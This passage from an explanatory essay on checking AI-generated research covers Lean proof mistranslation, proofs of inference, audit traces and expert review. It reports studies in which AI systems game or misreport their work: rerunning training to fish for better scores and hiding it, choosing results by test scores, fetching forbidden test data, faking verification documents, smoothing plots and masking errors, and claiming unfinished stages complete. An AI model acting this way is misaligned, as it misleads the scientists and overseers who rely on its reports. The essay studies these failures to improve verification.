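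Bastounis and colleagues began with the cubic from the Lean example above. They wrote a deliberately wrong argument, in which they factorised the cubic as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claimed that both factors are nonnegative. Both steps are wrong. At *x* = 0, the cubic equals 1 but the wrong factorisation gives −1, and the factor *x* − 1 is negative. They gave this argument to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

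That would satisfy anyone who wanted to know whether the inequality holds. But an author who wanted to know whether her own argument was right would be misled unless she noticed that the factors had changed. A correct argument can also be replaced. In a second example, GPT-6 Astra replaced a valid proof about symmetric matrices with a shorter valid proof that skipped the original's main step.

AI systems usually formalize a proof by writing it in Lean and revising it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process tests whether the final proof follows the original reasoning. If the original reasoning contains a real error, the model can get a proof accepted only by departing from that reasoning.

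Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof departs from the paper. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions *F* that repeat in two directions. Let N be the derivative along one fixed direction. The lemma gives a function N⁻¹*F* whose derivative in that direction is *F*, and it bounds the size of N⁻¹*F* and its first *m* derivatives. In the paper, the bound depends on *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because its bound depends on *F* and its first *m* + 5 derivatives.

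The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Any such *F* is a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole-number frequencies *k*. Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of roughly 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives enlarges it by roughly |*k*| to the power *m*. If *F* has *s* bounded derivatives, each wave starts no larger than a constant times (1 + |*k*|)⁻ˢ. The total is therefore at most a constant times the sum, over all *k*, of

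(1 + |*k*|)^(*m* + 1 − *s*).

In two dimensions, this sum is finite when the power is below −2. The paper uses *s* = *m* + 4, which gives a power of −3, and the Lean proof uses *s* = *m* + 5, which gives −4. Either choice works, so the lemma in the paper appears to be correct, but Lean did not check the paper's version.

The second departure is in the paper's equation (10.19), a bound on the effect of pressure that helps show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two flows. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, so the two bounds are hard to compare. The Lean proof splits up the calculation differently and avoids a theorem that the paper cites. In one respect it proves more, because its bound holds at every moment, while the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

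GPT-6 Astra identified each mismatch in a little over three minutes, but Bastounis and colleagues had told it which passage to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation. They then checked both cases by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They did not measure how often the model finds mismatches without such help or how many of its warnings are false, and two examples don't show what share of the paper differs from the code.

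### How much the mismatch matters

It makes no difference to the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues write that the code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". "Merely" understates a result that mathematicians had sought for decades, but the researchers are right that people also want other things from a proof.

The Lean check doesn't support using Lemma 8.6 with four extra derivatives in other work. It also doesn't show that the paper's explanation of why the fluid breaks down is sound. For now, the paper isn't much help in understanding the breakdown. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that it has been very difficult to extract human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that the paper "is not written for humans", though it might help the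 field after serious rewriting. A rewritten version would also need checking, because the Lean check would not cover it.

Members of the Lean community had already noticed this difficulty. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow distinguished a Lean proof of a well-known conjecture from a claim that Lean has validated some lemma in a preprint. He considered the second much harder to deal with, because an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean lemma was the same as the written one. Many people can agree in advance on the formal statement of a famous conjecture, but nobody does this for Lemma 8.6.

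One possible remedy is to have a model translate the accepted Lean proof back into English. Bastounis and colleagues reply that someone would then have to check that translation too. They are right, but comparing the statements of the lemmas takes much less work than comparing the proofs. If every lemma in a paper has a counterpart in Lean with the same statement, then every lemma is true, even if the paper's proofs differ from the Lean proofs. For Lemma 8.6, the authors could prove the four-derivative version in Lean, or change four derivatives to five in the paper and check that the later steps still work.

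Even comparing statements is a large job when there are many of them. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, according to Bastounis and colleagues. They also describe the project mentioned earlier, in which Meta translated 26 textbooks into Lean and produced about 45,000 verified declarations. The project's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, went through that book and could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error, although Lean had accepted the code.

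### Why no translator can always be right

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that the problem has no complete solution. Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one, *p*, and defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. A student could do the algebra, but the remark makes sense only if *n* exists.

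Take *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. For every *n* there is a solution, *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so the *n* in the definition does not exist, and neither does *r*. Lean will still accept a translation, because its standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. *r* then becomes 1 and the identity holds. Lean needs such conventions because its functions must always return something, but they allow a proof to be accepted even when the number it is meant to describe does not exist.

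A careful reader can catch the mistake in this case, but no program can catch it in every case, because polynomial equations can encode the behavior of computer programs. For any program, there is an equation with at most nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program stops on a given input. With the right polynomial, "*n* exists" therefore means "this program runs forever on at least one input".

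Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop on a given input (the halting problem). The question here is harder. Suppose a checker had a box that answers every halting question correctly. She could ask it about input 0, then 1, then 2, but if the program stops on every input, she would never finish. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using the box would work in every case either. A second theorem shows that more elaborate definitions can make the question harder without limit.

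These theorems apply to a translator that must always respond with either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists. They don't apply to one that can also answer "I can't tell whether *n* exists", or to one that asks the author for a proof that *n* exists, as a good referee probably would. Human translators face the same limit, since nobody has a general method for determining whether such an *n* exists. The theorems rule out a perfect automatic translator, but they don't show how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary mathematics. The Navier–Stokes and textbook examples are more relevant to that question, and nobody has yet measured the error rate on a large sample of research papers.

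### Proving which model produced an output

Cryptographers have developed a different kind of certificate, called a proof of inference, which shows that a particular AI model produced a particular output. This could be useful when outsiders can't run the model themselves, as with the unreleased model behind OpenAI's more than 700 manuscripts.

The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters calculated from its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In practice nobody can find different weights with the same fingerprint, so the company can't quietly substitute another model later. It then runs the model and records the computation as a long list of additions and multiplications. Cryptographic software encodes this record in polynomials so that certain polynomials are equal only if every step is correct.

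The checker compares the two polynomials at a random point, much as Freivalds's test compares two products at a random *r*. Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most a million, agree at no more than a million points. If the checker chooses her point from 10¹⁸ possibilities, two unequal polynomials pass with probability at most one in a trillion. As with the matrix product, the company must commit to its polynomials before it knows the point. Further cryptography can keep the weights secret while letting her check the result.

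If the proof is valid, she knows that the model with that fingerprint gave this output for this input, but not that the output is true. In the blood-pressure trial, such a proof would have established beyond reasonable doubt that the model wrote "12 points". A proof of inference for the climate paper would have confirmed that Grok wrote the text, but the critics' main complaint was about the material its users had given it. The proof also doesn't show how many other outputs the company threw away before choosing this one.

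Generating a proof also takes far more computing than running the model, and the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models write). Those agents ran code and read web pages too, which a proof about the model alone would not cover. Many proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI models usually run on rounded decimals, so the company may have to convert the model first. The converted model can give slightly different answers from the one people use.

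### Which claims can have certificates

A claim can have a certificate if everything that makes it true can be written down for the checker. This covers theorems, counterexamples to conjectures and solutions to equations. It also covers some numerical results, provided the program tracks the largest possible rounding error. The certificate may still be long. A system can show that a delivery van can visit 10,000 addresses in under 900 kilometres just by giving the route, but showing that no shorter route exists may require an enormous record of all the alternatives it ruled out.

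Most empirical claims depend on facts that aren't in the files. A certificate could confirm that the hundred recorded changes in the blood-pressure trial average 8 points, but not that the nurses took the readings properly or that all hundred patients existed. A digital signature from the monitor would show that a reading came from that device but wouldn't identify the person being measured.

The more important claim is about what the drug will do for a doctor's next patient. Even with perfect records, no calculation on the first hundred patients can prove this, because the next patient's reading isn't in the data. Statistics can estimate it, given assumptions about how the trial patients resemble later ones. Lean could verify every line of the statistics, but those assumptions would be hypotheses in the formal statement, and Lean's kernel doesn't check whether hypotheses are true of actual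 patients.

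## Records of how the result was produced

Even a statistical analysis that Lean has verified line by line may be one of many that the AI system ran. The published script contains only the analysis that the author kept, so readers can't tell from it how many others the system ran. That information is in the trace, the stored record of what the system did, including its prompts, actions, code versions, outputs and failed attempts.

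### What the final files leave out

Failed runs are the simplest omission. Suppose an AI agent attempts 100 tasks, crashes on 20 and succeeds on 48. Its success rate is 48% if the crashes count as failures and 60% if the author excludes them. Rerunning a script that reads only the 80 finished runs will give 60% every time. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular repositories for training and testing AI agents and found none that reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside its headline scores. The paper also documented 37 cases in which the choice of reporting rules could change a success rate, cost or timing.

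The goal can change along the way too. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by The AI Scientist, an automated research system from Sakana AI. The goal was to make training a neural network more efficient without losing accuracy. The new method was more accurate but less efficient, so it had failed. The finished paper still claimed improved training efficiency and gave the accuracy as its main evidence. The accuracy figures may well be correct, and a reader who doesn't know the original goal has little reason to object.

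The final files also may not show what the system saw. A test set measures how well a method works on new cases only if the system didn't use it to develop the method. The published script may correctly load the test set once, at the end, even though the system looked at the test scores after every earlier attempt.

### Twenty analyses of noise

Discarded analyses can make a result worthless even if every published line is correct. Suppose a drug does nothing, and an AI system tests it separately on the patients of twenty clinics. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. The chance that at least one of them does so is

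1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The system then writes a paper about the clinic where the drug seemed to work, and publishes that clinic's data and the script. Rerunning or reimplementing the script will give the same result, and a second model will find no mistake in the calculation because the calculation is correct.

A reader who knows about the other nineteen tests can correct for them, most simply by dividing the 5% threshold by twenty and accepting a finding only at the 0.25% level. The chance of any false finding then falls to 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or 4.9%. But she can't tell from the published files that she needs to divide by twenty.

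The number of tests the system ran also changes how strong the evidence is, even if the published numbers are the same. Suppose each test would detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time. If the system ran only one test, a positive result is 16 times as likely with a real effect as without one. If it ran twenty, the chance of at least one positive result is 92% if the drug worked in one clinic and 64% if it did nothing. A positive result is then only 1.4 times as likely with a real effect.

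The 64% figure applies only if the tests are independent. Twenty different analyses of the same patients would overlap, so the chance of a false finding would be lower. But an AI system can run more than twenty tests, and with a hundred independent tests the chance is 99.4%.

Selecting the best of many attempts is a problem when a score depends partly on luck, because luck probably raised the best score more than the others. For some results, selection does no harm. OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 problems to produce its October papers, and its failures don't weaken any proof that Lean accepted. They matter only to someone who wants to know how good the model is or what a proof costs. Choosing the cheapest of a thousand delivery routes is also harmless, since anyone can add up the cost exactly.

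### Models that fished for better scores

Two leading models recently did this on purpose, or at least knowingly. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time to invent a better way of training a language model. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that when the models struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so repeating them can make a useless method look good.

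Suppose the scores of identical training runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then score about 1.5 points above the average. If the author publishes the model from that run, anyone who tests it on the same questions will get the same inflated score. Training it again from scratch would probably give a lower score, but few readers will pay to do that.

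According to the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. After they excluded the gains from reruns and allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement and Fable 5's achieved none.

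Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so someone checking them sentence by sentence might have found nothing to correct. The newer GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, scored higher with a method based on part of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO".

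### Hidden faults in two AI scientist systems

Epoch's researchers could read the transcripts because they had run the experiment themselves. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much such access helps with two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and Sakana's AI Scientist v2.

Researchers tested AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory on an invented task that neither system could have seen before: working out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test set, so a legitimate method should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its twenty runs and 97% in a fourth. It had used a small sample of the data or made up new data, rather than using the test answers, and its papers sometimes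 failed to disclose this. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its twenty runs and disclosed neither.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. They gave each system five finished experiments, ranked in the same order on the training data, the validation data (which researchers use to compare methods during development) and the test data. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system should ignore the test scores at this stage, so reversing them should not change its choice.

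| System | Chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores | Same, with test scores reversed | Chose the one with the worst training and validation scores | Same, with test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

When the weakest experiment had the best test score, AI Scientist v2 chose it nearly half the time. As with the twenty clinics, a high score is partly luck when the system picks it from several. The published code would contain one method and one test score, with no record of the other four.

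Luo and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four faults: unfair choice of benchmarks, leaked test data, misused measures and selective reporting. For each fault they assembled 200 examples, half of which had it, and planted some of the faults themselves. The model was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. It caught 67% of the selective reporting with the logs and code, up from 32% without them. It still raised a false alarm on 30% of the examples without the fault.

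Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on papers that evaluate public policies. In eighteen months, the share of errors that the best checker found rose from about 30% to 99%, though the 99% is for a test with one error at a time and doesn't count false alarms. A current model would probably make much better use of the logs than Gemini 2.5 Flash did. It might also find more in the paper, but it can't count discarded experiments that the paper never mentions.

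### Auditing DiscoveryAgent

The strongest evidence for keeping records comes from *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), which describes a research system of the same name that saves its state after every step, along with each version of its code. A scientist can then question an "audit agent", an AI model that searches these records and cites the evidence for its answers.

To test the records, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying variable stars and falsified 25 of them. Some changes inflated a number, and others removed a caveat or described a check that never took place. They made five such sets. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

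They scored the auditor with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 if the auditor finds every error without a false alarm. If 25 claims are false and the auditor flags 20 claims, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its recall is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and its F1 is 0.67.

With DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor scored 0.965, roughly what it would get by missing one of the 25 errors and raising one false alarm. With the report alone, it scored 0.268, about the same as finding four errors and raising no false alarms.

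The low score needs careful interpretation, because an auditor that flagged all 50 claims without reading them would have scored 0.67. Only the label "misrepresented" counted as a detection, so an auditor that sensibly answered "uncertain" when it had nothing to compare a number with would also have scored badly. The gap still shows that the records contained what the auditor needed. But the test favoured records, because each planted error contradicted something DiscoveryAgent had stored. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures whether a report matches the record, not whether the science is right.

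Queen and colleagues ran the same test on two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent, and the auditors did less well with those records. In one Kosmos claim, they raised the share of stars with measurements in a particular colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the main summary in Kosmos's records pointed to another file for the true figure. The coding agent had warned in its report that it used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The researchers deleted the warning, and all three auditors missed this. The evidence was in the record but spread over separate experiments.

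In a second experiment, eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find mistakes in an AI-written paper containing 36 planted errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had DiscoveryAgent's records and an audit agent.

| Average per person | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

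The four people in the first group found one planted error between them. The difference between the groups is large, but with four people in each, one unusually good or careless reader could change the averages a lot. The team that ran the study had also built the system. The first group had to work without any AI tools, so the study can't separate the value of the records from the value of an AI model's help. The automated experiment is better evidence for the records because it kept the auditor the same. Even the group with the audit agent found only about a tenth of the errors in its hour.

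An audit agent also found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded some of the test data, against its instructions, while building a program to predict how mutations affect proteins. The audit agent identified the round of work in which this happened. The team went back to the saved state from the end of round five, blocked the sources of the data and resumed from there. In the same study, Queen and colleagues had to exclude Kosmos from the comparison because it had fetched the benchmark's answers from the internet.

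In a project on autoimmune disease, auditing exposed a mistake in biology. DiscoveryAgent had tried to find families of related genes by grouping those whose names began with the same letters. This put every gene starting with "CD" into one family and undermined the conclusion of that round. The names were visible in the code, but a biologist who read only the final report would have had no reason to look for them.

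### Linking each claim to its evidence

Queen and colleagues write of records with millions of lines of logs and code, which no scientist could review before each decision. In practice an AI model has to do most of the reading, and it can have the same blind spots as any other AI checker. Rasheed and colleagues therefore want every important claim linked to the evidence for and against it, in addition to a log of actions. In the blood-pressure trial, a line in the log might record that forty patients stopped early. That line is much more useful if the sentence about a 12-point fall links to it.

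Google has built a system along these lines. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) states the system's principle that every claim must have a recorded chain of evidence and that the chain must actually support the claim. A citation leads to a real paper, a number to a line in the experiment's log, and a description of a method to the code that ran.

Google's team also audited 75 papers by five AI research systems, all using the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *ScientistOne* reports the results.

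| System | Reported score matched a rerun | Programs that broke the task's rules | References that don't exist | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
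| ScientistOne (Google) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Google designed both the audit and the winning system, while the other systems had to work on tasks they weren't designed for. The team had to rewrite many of AI Scientist v2's instructions, and it attributes most of that system's rule-breaking to its poor fit with the tasks. Some of the mismatched scores also had innocent causes, such as missing files.

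Four of AI Scientist v2's seven mismatches came from selection, with the system submitting one program but reporting the score of another. In one case, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper claimed 25.39. The higher number came from a side experiment in which the system had changed part of its method to see what that part contributed. Another of the four papers understated its program's score.

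The 25.39 was in the system's log, so a checker who asked only whether each number in the paper had a source would have passed it. The link also has to lead to the right experiment. ScientistOne links each number to a line in its log as it writes, and its software confirmed 627 of 639 links, allowing the two numbers to differ by up to 5%. The "12 points" in the blood-pressure paper would also pass this check, because the log would contain the 12 that the script printed.

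None of the audit's four checks counts the attempts made before the reported one. This does little harm on most of these tasks, because the evaluation program gives nearly the same score each time. In a drug trial, however, the audit would fail to catch a case like the twenty clinics.

### How often developers publish their records

Most developers don't publish enough for this kind of audit. Code was common in the survey by Ding and colleagues, but only 38% of the 24 systems came with random seeds or traces. The share with full traces may be lower, because either one was enough to count and a random seed is a number that contains no record of discarded experiments. Equally few described a way to check whether their results were new.

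Ding and colleagues started with 125 candidates and coded the systems from the full text of their papers. A second person repeated the coding and mostly agreed with the original about which files the developers had released. Agreement was lower on how the systems checked for novelty and whether the authors had disclosed how they selected results, so those figures are less reliable.

Publishing a trace also doesn't rule out selective reporting, because a trace covers only the work that someone chose to record. A company could start fifty runs, publish the complete log of the best one and never mention the others. Luo and colleagues concede that their methods might not catch misconduct that never appears in the logs. The number of runs matters as much as the number of analyses within each one, so a reader would need a record of every run the company started, ideally one that the company couldn't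 edit afterwards.

### Mossel's argument about training data

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, asks for much more than the trace. When a company announces that its model reasoned its way to a new result, the model may have learned the result from its training data, perhaps in different words or another language. Outsiders can't search those data, and without the transcript they can't tell how much of the idea came from the people who wrote the prompts. Mossel concludes that such claims fail the philosopher Karl Popper's test for a scientific statement, which is that evidence must be able to refute it.

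As a remedy, Mossel proposes publishing the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the full log of prompts and responses. IBM has released the first three for its Granite models, but no major commercial developer makes its training data public.

For a mathematical theorem, this argument is about who deserves the credit. Suppose somebody found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in a forgotten paper that had been in the model's training data. OpenAI would have to withdraw any claim that its model discovered the proof, and the paper's author would deserve the credit. But the theorem would still be true, and Lean would still accept the proof. Mossel also points out that companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat a discovery. That is a problem for someone studying how the model works, but a reader can check the proof without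 rerunning the model.

"Unrefutable" is also too strong, even for claims about reasoning. A single earlier source refutes a claim of novelty, and GPT-6 Astra's transcript showed where its training method came from. Epoch also did not need to search the training data to test whether models could invent a method, because it chose one that the first two models had not seen. Mossel similarly suggests comparing how well models do on old and recent knowledge. Still, failing to find an earlier source is weak evidence that none exists, and only the developer can search the training data properly.

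Training data do matter to the truth of a result when the result is about performance on new cases. Suppose an AI system's reported result is that it can predict which patients will benefit from the blood-pressure drug, and it gets 95 of the hundred trial patients right. If the trial's results were in its training data, it may have memorized them. The count would be correct and the log of the test would show no errors, but the system might do no better than guessing for a patient who wasn't in the trial.

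## Review by subject-matter experts

A specialist in drug trials would probably think to ask whether the trial's results were in the training data. She would also notice that even the corrected figure for the blood-pressure drug, an average fall of 8 points, doesn't show that the drug works. People often join such trials because a recent reading was high. Blood pressure goes up and down, so their next reading is likely to be lower whatever they take. If the average reading in a similar group on dummy pills fell by 5 points, the drug accounts for only about 3 of the 8.

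The script can have no mistakes here, and the sentence about the patients who received the drug can be true, but a doctor wants to know something else.

### What experts notice

Oppenheim's main objection to the Hsu paper was similar: the equations were correct but tested the wrong property. An expert also knows which assumptions tend to fail in her field. For example, an analysis may treat every patient's reading as separate evidence when one clinic's faulty cuff has shifted thirty of them in the same direction. She also knows roughly what numbers to expect. A fall of 12 points wouldn't surprise her, but a fall of 60 would, because a drop that large would make patients faint.

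An expert may also know that the result isn't new. OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026 and said that nobody had made progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts who read the paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. Lean can't detect this, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

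AI models can raise such points too. But in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, human referees wrote most of the comments on novelty and on the paper as a whole.

### Schwartz's calculation with Claude

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a textbook on quantum field theory, tested how far an AI model could get under an expert's supervision. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he had Claude Opus 4.5 do a research calculation and write the paper. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published his account of the experiment, *Vibe physics* (2026).

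The calculation concerns the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. Physicists summarise the shape of the debris in a single number, the C-parameter. If the particles have momenta of size *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

C = 3 × (sum of *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ sin²θᵢⱼ over all pairs) / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …)²,

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between particles *i* and *j*. Two particles flying apart in opposite directions give C = 0. Three with equal momenta, 120 degrees apart, give 3 × (3 × 0.75) / 9 = 0.75, and no other arrangement of three particles gives more.

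In the simplest approximation, the collision produces at most three particles, so the predicted distribution stops abruptly at 0.75, a point called the Sudakov shoulder. In reality, extra low-energy particles push some collisions past that point. Physicists can add corrections for these particles one at a time, but close to 0.75 the corrections contain logarithms that grow without limit and make the prediction meaningless. Schwartz wanted Claude to add up the most important logarithms from all the corrections at once, a technique called resummation, which gives a sensible prediction.

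He picked a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step. He limited himself to text instructions and did not edit the files or paste in his own calculations, though he could pass on work by GPT and Gemini. When he asked the leading models for the whole paper in one request, they all failed, so he had three models draw up a plan with 102 tasks, and Claude worked through them one by one. At one point Claude reported finishing a stage after doing 7 of the 14 tasks.

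After three days, Claude had written a 20-page draft with equations, references, and plots in which the theory agreed with a standard simulation. The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that some formulas didn't match Claude's own notes. A term containing ln 3 also seemed off to him, and when he asked about it, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". It had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatch.

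Claude fixed these faults, and when Schwartz asked it to look for more, it found none. He then asked for a plot with a band showing the uncertainty from three parts of the calculation. Claude decided that the uncertainty from one part was too large and left it out. It also altered the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked excellent, and Schwartz says that the correct plot in the final paper looks similar, so a reader couldn't have told from the pictures alone which one was fake.

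The worst error was in the "factorization formula" at the start of the paper, which splits the problem into pieces that physicists can calculate separately. Every later result depended on this formula, and Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first, and he needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem. Correcting the error was much easier. Schwartz told Claude that its treatment of particles travelling close together was wrong and that it had to derive a new function for them from first principles, which Claude did.

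There were many smaller faults.

| What Claude did | How it came to light | Why it was easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper | Schwartz challenged the documents | They appealed to a standard consistency condition |
| Asserted how extra radiation changes C, without deriving it | The setup seemed off to Schwartz, who asked Claude to start from scratch | The calculation was supposed to be straightforward |
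| Simplified a formula by analogy with other examples | Hours of debugging | The simplified formula passed one test automatically |
| Left a stray log(4π) in a result | Schwartz went through the calculation himself | GPT and Gemini had missed it too |

The last one is a good example of what an expert recognises. Calculations of this kind produce infinite terms, which physicists remove by a convention that also removes a log(4π). Anyone else would take a leftover log(4π) for an ordinary constant, but someone who has used the convention for years will see it as a sign that something has gone wrong.

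Claude also failed to identify which tests to run on its own work. One standard test checks that the answer doesn't depend on an arbitrary energy scale that physicists introduce during the calculation. Another checks that the new formula, expanded into separate corrections, reproduces the ones physicists have already calculated. Each test exposed mistakes. Claude could run each one in about five minutes, but only after Schwartz had named it.

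A non-expert could have rerun the code and got the same plots. If she had asked Claude to check its work, it would have replied that everything was fine. Asking other models would have helped, since GPT and Claude caught some of each other's errors, but Schwartz still found terms that all three models had missed. Pressing Claude harder might have made matters worse, because Schwartz found that under pressure it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want. It would probably do the same for a user who wanted a wrong answer.

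The finished paper came out on 5 January 2026 after 110 drafts and includes a new factorization theorem. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI, so his supervision was worth the time. But this is only one project, and he was judging his own paper. Claude Opus 4.5 is also a year old now, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, though they still make their results look better than they are, as the write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment showed.

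### An audit of OpenAI's ten August results

Mathematics should be the easiest case for expert review, because Lean can do the most tedious part. The ten results of August 2026 all came with formal proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean.

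In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined what reviewers had established about the ten results by late August. They studied 18 written assessments, one to three for each result, and later research that used or extended the results. They did not reconstruct the proofs.

No confirmed substantive error remained in any of the ten principal results. That is reassuring, but less so than if 18 reviewers had found no errors, because some people may have written more than one assessment and some assessments covered only part of a proof. One reviewer of the first result independently recalculated its central constant, about 0.6044, and accepted the argument as consistent without deriving all the estimates behind it. If one of those estimates were wrong, the reviewer might have missed it. Sienicki and Sienicki disclose that they also organised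 the review project and wrote some of the material they were assessing.

They sort findings into four kinds: a confirmed error, a gap in the proof, a missing explanation that a reader can fill in, and "verification incomplete", which means nobody has checked a step deeply enough to say whether it is right. The last label is useful because a reviewer who gets stuck might otherwise feel obliged to call the step right or wrong.

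The eighth result is an inequality about the volume of certain shapes (Ehrhart's volume conjecture). Neither reviewer found a confirmed error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones. The second reviewer thought several analytic steps were too compressed for anyone to verify independently. The inequality also has a Lean proof, so the doubt may concern only the written argument.

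The sixth result produced an objection that turned out to be wrong. It concerns players who share entangled particles and play many copies of a game at once, and it shows that their chance of winning every copy shrinks exponentially as the number of copies grows. One step of the proof uses the condition

(1 / (*n* − |*D*|)) × Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ.

Here *D* is a set of copies that the players have already won, the sum is over the other copies, and Wᵢ means winning copy *i*. The bar over the W means "not", so the condition is that the players' average chance of losing a remaining copy is greater than δ.

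An early audit, to which Sienicki and Sienicki contributed, reported that the proof had confused winning with losing. But the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar that marks losing in the formula. Suppose the players win 99% of the remaining copies and δ is 5%. Their chance of losing is 1%, so they don't meet the condition. Without the bar, the formula compares 99% with 5%, and they easily meet the condition. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but that formula wasn't in OpenAI's paper. Once the reviewers looked at the typeset page, they withdrew the objection and recorded why.

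A false alarm like this can do damage if it spreads before someone corrects it. Anyone who gives an AI model text extracted from a PDF runs the same risk.

Some of the strongest support for the ten results came from mathematicians who were trying to prove something else. The seventh result concerns finding the point of an *n*-dimensional grid that is closest to a given target. OpenAI proved that, under standard assumptions, it is hard even to find a point whose distance is within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the shortest. Sienicki and Sienicki describe later work in which Song raised the factor to nearly *n*^(1/8). For a grid with 100 million dimensions, OpenAI's factor is about 1.05 and Song's is nearly 10. Any efficient method that achieved the smaller factor would also achieve the larger one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's as long as the two use the same definitions.

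The fourth result received weaker support. OpenAI proved that there are infinitely many counterexamples to a 1980s conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Zhou, working separately, found one pair of groups that refutes it. Zhou's pair would still refute the conjecture if OpenAI's proof were wrong, but only OpenAI's proof shows that there are infinitely many counterexamples. The two results are independent of each other, but both involved OpenAI's models, since Zhou had help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

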